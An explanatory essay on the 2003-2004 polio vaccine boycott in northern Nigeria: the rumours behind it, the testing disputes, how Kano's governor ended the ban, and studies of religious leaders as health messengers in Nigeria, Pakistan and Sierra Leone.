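In April 2003 Olusegun Obasanjo, a born-again Christian from the south-west, won re-election as president against Muhammadu Buhari, a northern Muslim. Kano, the state at the centre of the polio vaccine boycott, elected Ibrahim Shekarau, from Buhari's party, as governor. On 21 July, at a meeting of Muslim organisations, an emir (a traditional ruler) said his people feared the vaccine was meant to reduce the number of Muslims. Some senior emirs dismissed this. But Datti Ahmed, a Kano doctor who led the Supreme Council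 for Sharia in Nigeria, told journalists he suspected the vaccine contained HIV and drugs that cause infertility (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009, *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*).

Ghinai and colleagues count five northern states that stopped using the polio vaccine. Four resumed within a few months, and Kano resumed after about a year. Nigerian states run basic health care, so a governor could order a halt to the campaign, even for children whose parents wanted them vaccinated.

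### Why people believed the rumour

People in Kano had a recent reason to distrust foreign medicine. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic there on 100 children and gave 100 others the standard drug. Five children died in the first group and six in the second, so the new drug does not seem to have been deadlier. The scandal was about informed consent. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) reports that families accused Pfizer of experimenting on their children without it, and that a Nigerian government panel called the trial illegal. Pfizer said it had acted in the children's best interests.

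Other events made the rumour easier to believe. The United States had invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in March 2003, and many northerners concluded that it was fighting Muslims. In the 1980s a Nigerian government had tried to limit women to four children each, and some people had connected vaccination with that policy ever since. People also found it odd that strangers went door to door giving away polio vaccine in places where clinics lacked basic medicines and most families worried more about malaria than polio.

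One complaint, from the emir of Dutse, was partly correct. He asked why Nigerian children should take an oral vaccine that was not good enough for American ones. The United States and other rich countries had switched to an injected vaccine because the oral one contains live virus and in rare cases causes paralysis. In Nigeria, where polio was still spreading, the oral vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused. But an official who told the emir that it carried no risk would have been wrong, and would have given him another reason for distrust.

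### Tests that did not reassure

In October 2003 the federal government appointed a committee to check the vaccine and sent samples abroad. Ahmed's council rejected the committee's report, complaining that Muslims were not properly represented. The government then appointed a second committee, with members from another Muslim organisation. The council rejected them too and asked to choose its own experts.

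In January 2004 Kano's government argued that it was a lesser evil to lose "two, three, four, five even ten children" to polio than to let hundreds of thousands of girls become infertile. Anyone who believed the rumour could find this reasonable. Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat whom the UN sent to negotiate, made the same kind of argument for vaccination. He told Ahmed and the governor that if they were wrong, they were condemning children to a life of misery. He did not win them over at once but thought he had created some doubt.

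In February the government agreed to joint testing. Representatives of the states and religious groups went to South Africa, India and Indonesia to see the vaccine tested. The testing made things worse at first. Haruna Kaita, a Nigerian professor of pharmacy who led the team in India, announced that he had found traces of the hormone oestrogen and called the vaccine "unwholesome, substandard and fake". The eradication campaign blamed slightly impure water in the tests and said even the amount he reported could not affect anyone's health. Years later, Kaita told Ghinai and colleagues that the campaign had refused to discuss the science with northern researchers and had treated a simple question as a matter of religion or politics.

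### How Kano backed down

Meanwhile, the campaign looked for supporters who were clearly not Western. In October 2003 the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, which represents 57 states, called for faster progress against polio. Nearly all its members had already eliminated the disease, many with the same vaccine. Senior Islamic scholars in Egypt and Saudi Arabia issued rulings in favour of vaccination. Gambari, the son of a northern emir, visited the Sultan of Sokoto, northern Nigeria's highest-ranking Muslim leader. In March 2004 the sultan publicly declared the vaccine safe. By April Kano's governor was the only official still refusing, according to Kaufmann and Feldbaum.

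Several things then gave Shekarau a way out:

- WHO normally dealt only with national governments, but its polio envoy, David Heymann, spoke to him directly and suggested that a panel of paediatricians recommend restarting vaccination.
- Officials let him know that Saudi Arabia might require travellers from Kano to be vaccinated before the pilgrimage to Mecca. If the guardian of Islam's holiest sites demanded the vaccine, it was hard to call it a plot against Muslims.
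- Kano's own team approved a vaccine made in Indonesia, a Muslim-majority country, and UNICEF quietly arranged to supply it.

Kano resumed vaccination in the summer of 2004, and Shekarau had his daughter vaccinated in public. Nigeria had been using Indonesian vaccine for years before the boycott.

The delay led to an outbreak that cost more than $500 million to control. Nigeria had 202 polio cases in 2002 and 782 in 2004, according to America Abroad Media's *The Campaign to Kick Polio Out of Nigeria*, and Ghinai and colleagues report 1,143 for 2006. The virus spread to 20 countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, including Indonesia.

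### Persuasion or a political deal

Many of the people Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed suspected that Shekarau had ended the boycott in return for something from the federal government. If he did, the case is weak evidence about how to persuade a distrustful audience. A WHO official told Ghinai and colleagues that Kano had used polio to get more federal money. The United States Institute of Peace concludes that the boycott began in communities but political and religious leaders took it over for their own ends.

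Nobody has produced evidence of a deal, and some interviewees doubted that one could have stayed secret. But the switch to Indonesian vaccine supports the objection. Nigeria already used that vaccine, so the switch could hardly have removed a danger, but it let the governor change his policy without admitting a mistake.

But a governor needs such an excuse only if his voters believe the rumour. John Campbell, then the American ambassador, thought the fear had started among ordinary people and that their leaders had reluctantly given in. So bargaining may explain why Shekarau lifted the ban, but it could not make parents accept the vaccine. Cases were higher two years after the ban than during it, and some fathers were still refusing. In 2008 uptake in Gezawa, a district of Kano, was so low that the authorities tried a new community campaign there, which Nasiru, Aliyu and colleagues studied.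 Weak clinics also contributed, since only about 4% of northern children had received all their routine vaccinations in 2003. WHO did not certify Nigeria free of wild polio until 2020.

In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops also claimed that a polio vaccine contained oestrogen and called for a boycott, but theirs failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the difference to northern Nigeria's history, including the Pfizer trial and people's low use of modern health care. The bishops also lacked Shekarau's power to cancel the campaign and could only ask parents to refuse the vaccine.

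### What religious and traditional leaders can change

The best-designed test of such leaders in Nigerian vaccination took place in Cross River, a mostly Christian state in the south. Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action*, randomly chose four of eight local government areas. In those four they trained village heads, clan heads and religious leaders in eight sessions over 18 months. The leaders then talked about vaccination at community meetings, in churches and in a mosque. Surveys of about 2,550 children under two, before and after, gave these results:

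| Children who had | With trained leaders | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccinations | 7%, then 0.4% | 10%, then 10% |
| All vaccinations due at their age | 46%, then 52% | 48%, then 55% |
| Measles vaccine on time | 19%, then 41% | 24%, then 24% |

The leaders apparently brought in nearly all the families who had avoided vaccination altogether, but they did not increase the share of children who were fully up to date, possibly because most clinics vaccinated only once a month. The researchers also trained health workers and revived village health committees, so the leaders may not have caused all of the improvement. The trial was small, with only four areas in each group. It is also only indirect evidence about Kano, because these parents had not spent a year hearing that the vaccine was poison.

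An experiment in 886 Pakistani villages during the COVID-19 pandemic better isolated the messenger's effect. Some villagers received a phone call with health advice from a charity. Others received the call and also heard their local imam endorse the advice over a loudspeaker. A third group received neither. People cut back on work and social contact significantly only where the imam had spoken. This result is clearer than those of most tests of party leaders as messengers for COVID-19 vaccines, perhaps because the imams were neighbours and were not seeking election.

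Religious leaders first have to agree to deliver the message. In another Pakistani trial, reported in IPA's *Persuading Religious Leaders to Encourage Compliance with COVID-19 Measures in Pakistan*, researchers telephoned some of a sample of 819 religious leaders. Those who got a call were 25% more likely to tell worshippers they must wear a mask. Adding religious arguments to the call made no difference.

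During the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, religious leaders helped change the burial advice as well as deliver it. Families traditionally wash their dead, but the body of an Ebola victim is highly infectious. After talking to religious leaders, health authorities let burial teams perform a dry version of the ritual washing, wrap the body in a shroud and have a cleric say the final prayer while relatives watched.

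*Engaging religious leaders to promote safe burial practices* (Lyons, Winters and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 3,540 people from December 2014. Among those who had heard an imam or pastor warn against touching the dead, 89% intended to accept a safe burial, compared with 77% of those who had not. Those who had heard the warning were also more willing to wait two days or more for a burial team. But 95% of each group intended not to touch the body. People were not randomly assigned to hear the warning, so those who heard it may simply have been better informed in general.

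Changing what the campaign offers may help with polio too. In a randomised trial in conflict-affected parts of Pakistan, refusals fell when health workers gave polio vaccine together with other care for mothers and children. The researchers suggested that this combination might persuade communities and religious leaders better than a campaign against polio alone, according to The Communication Initiative's *Community Engagement and Integrated Health and Polio Immunisation Campaigns*. Datti Ahmed had made a similar case in 2003, when he said that sincere donors would help Nigeria fight the diseases that killed more of its children than polio did.
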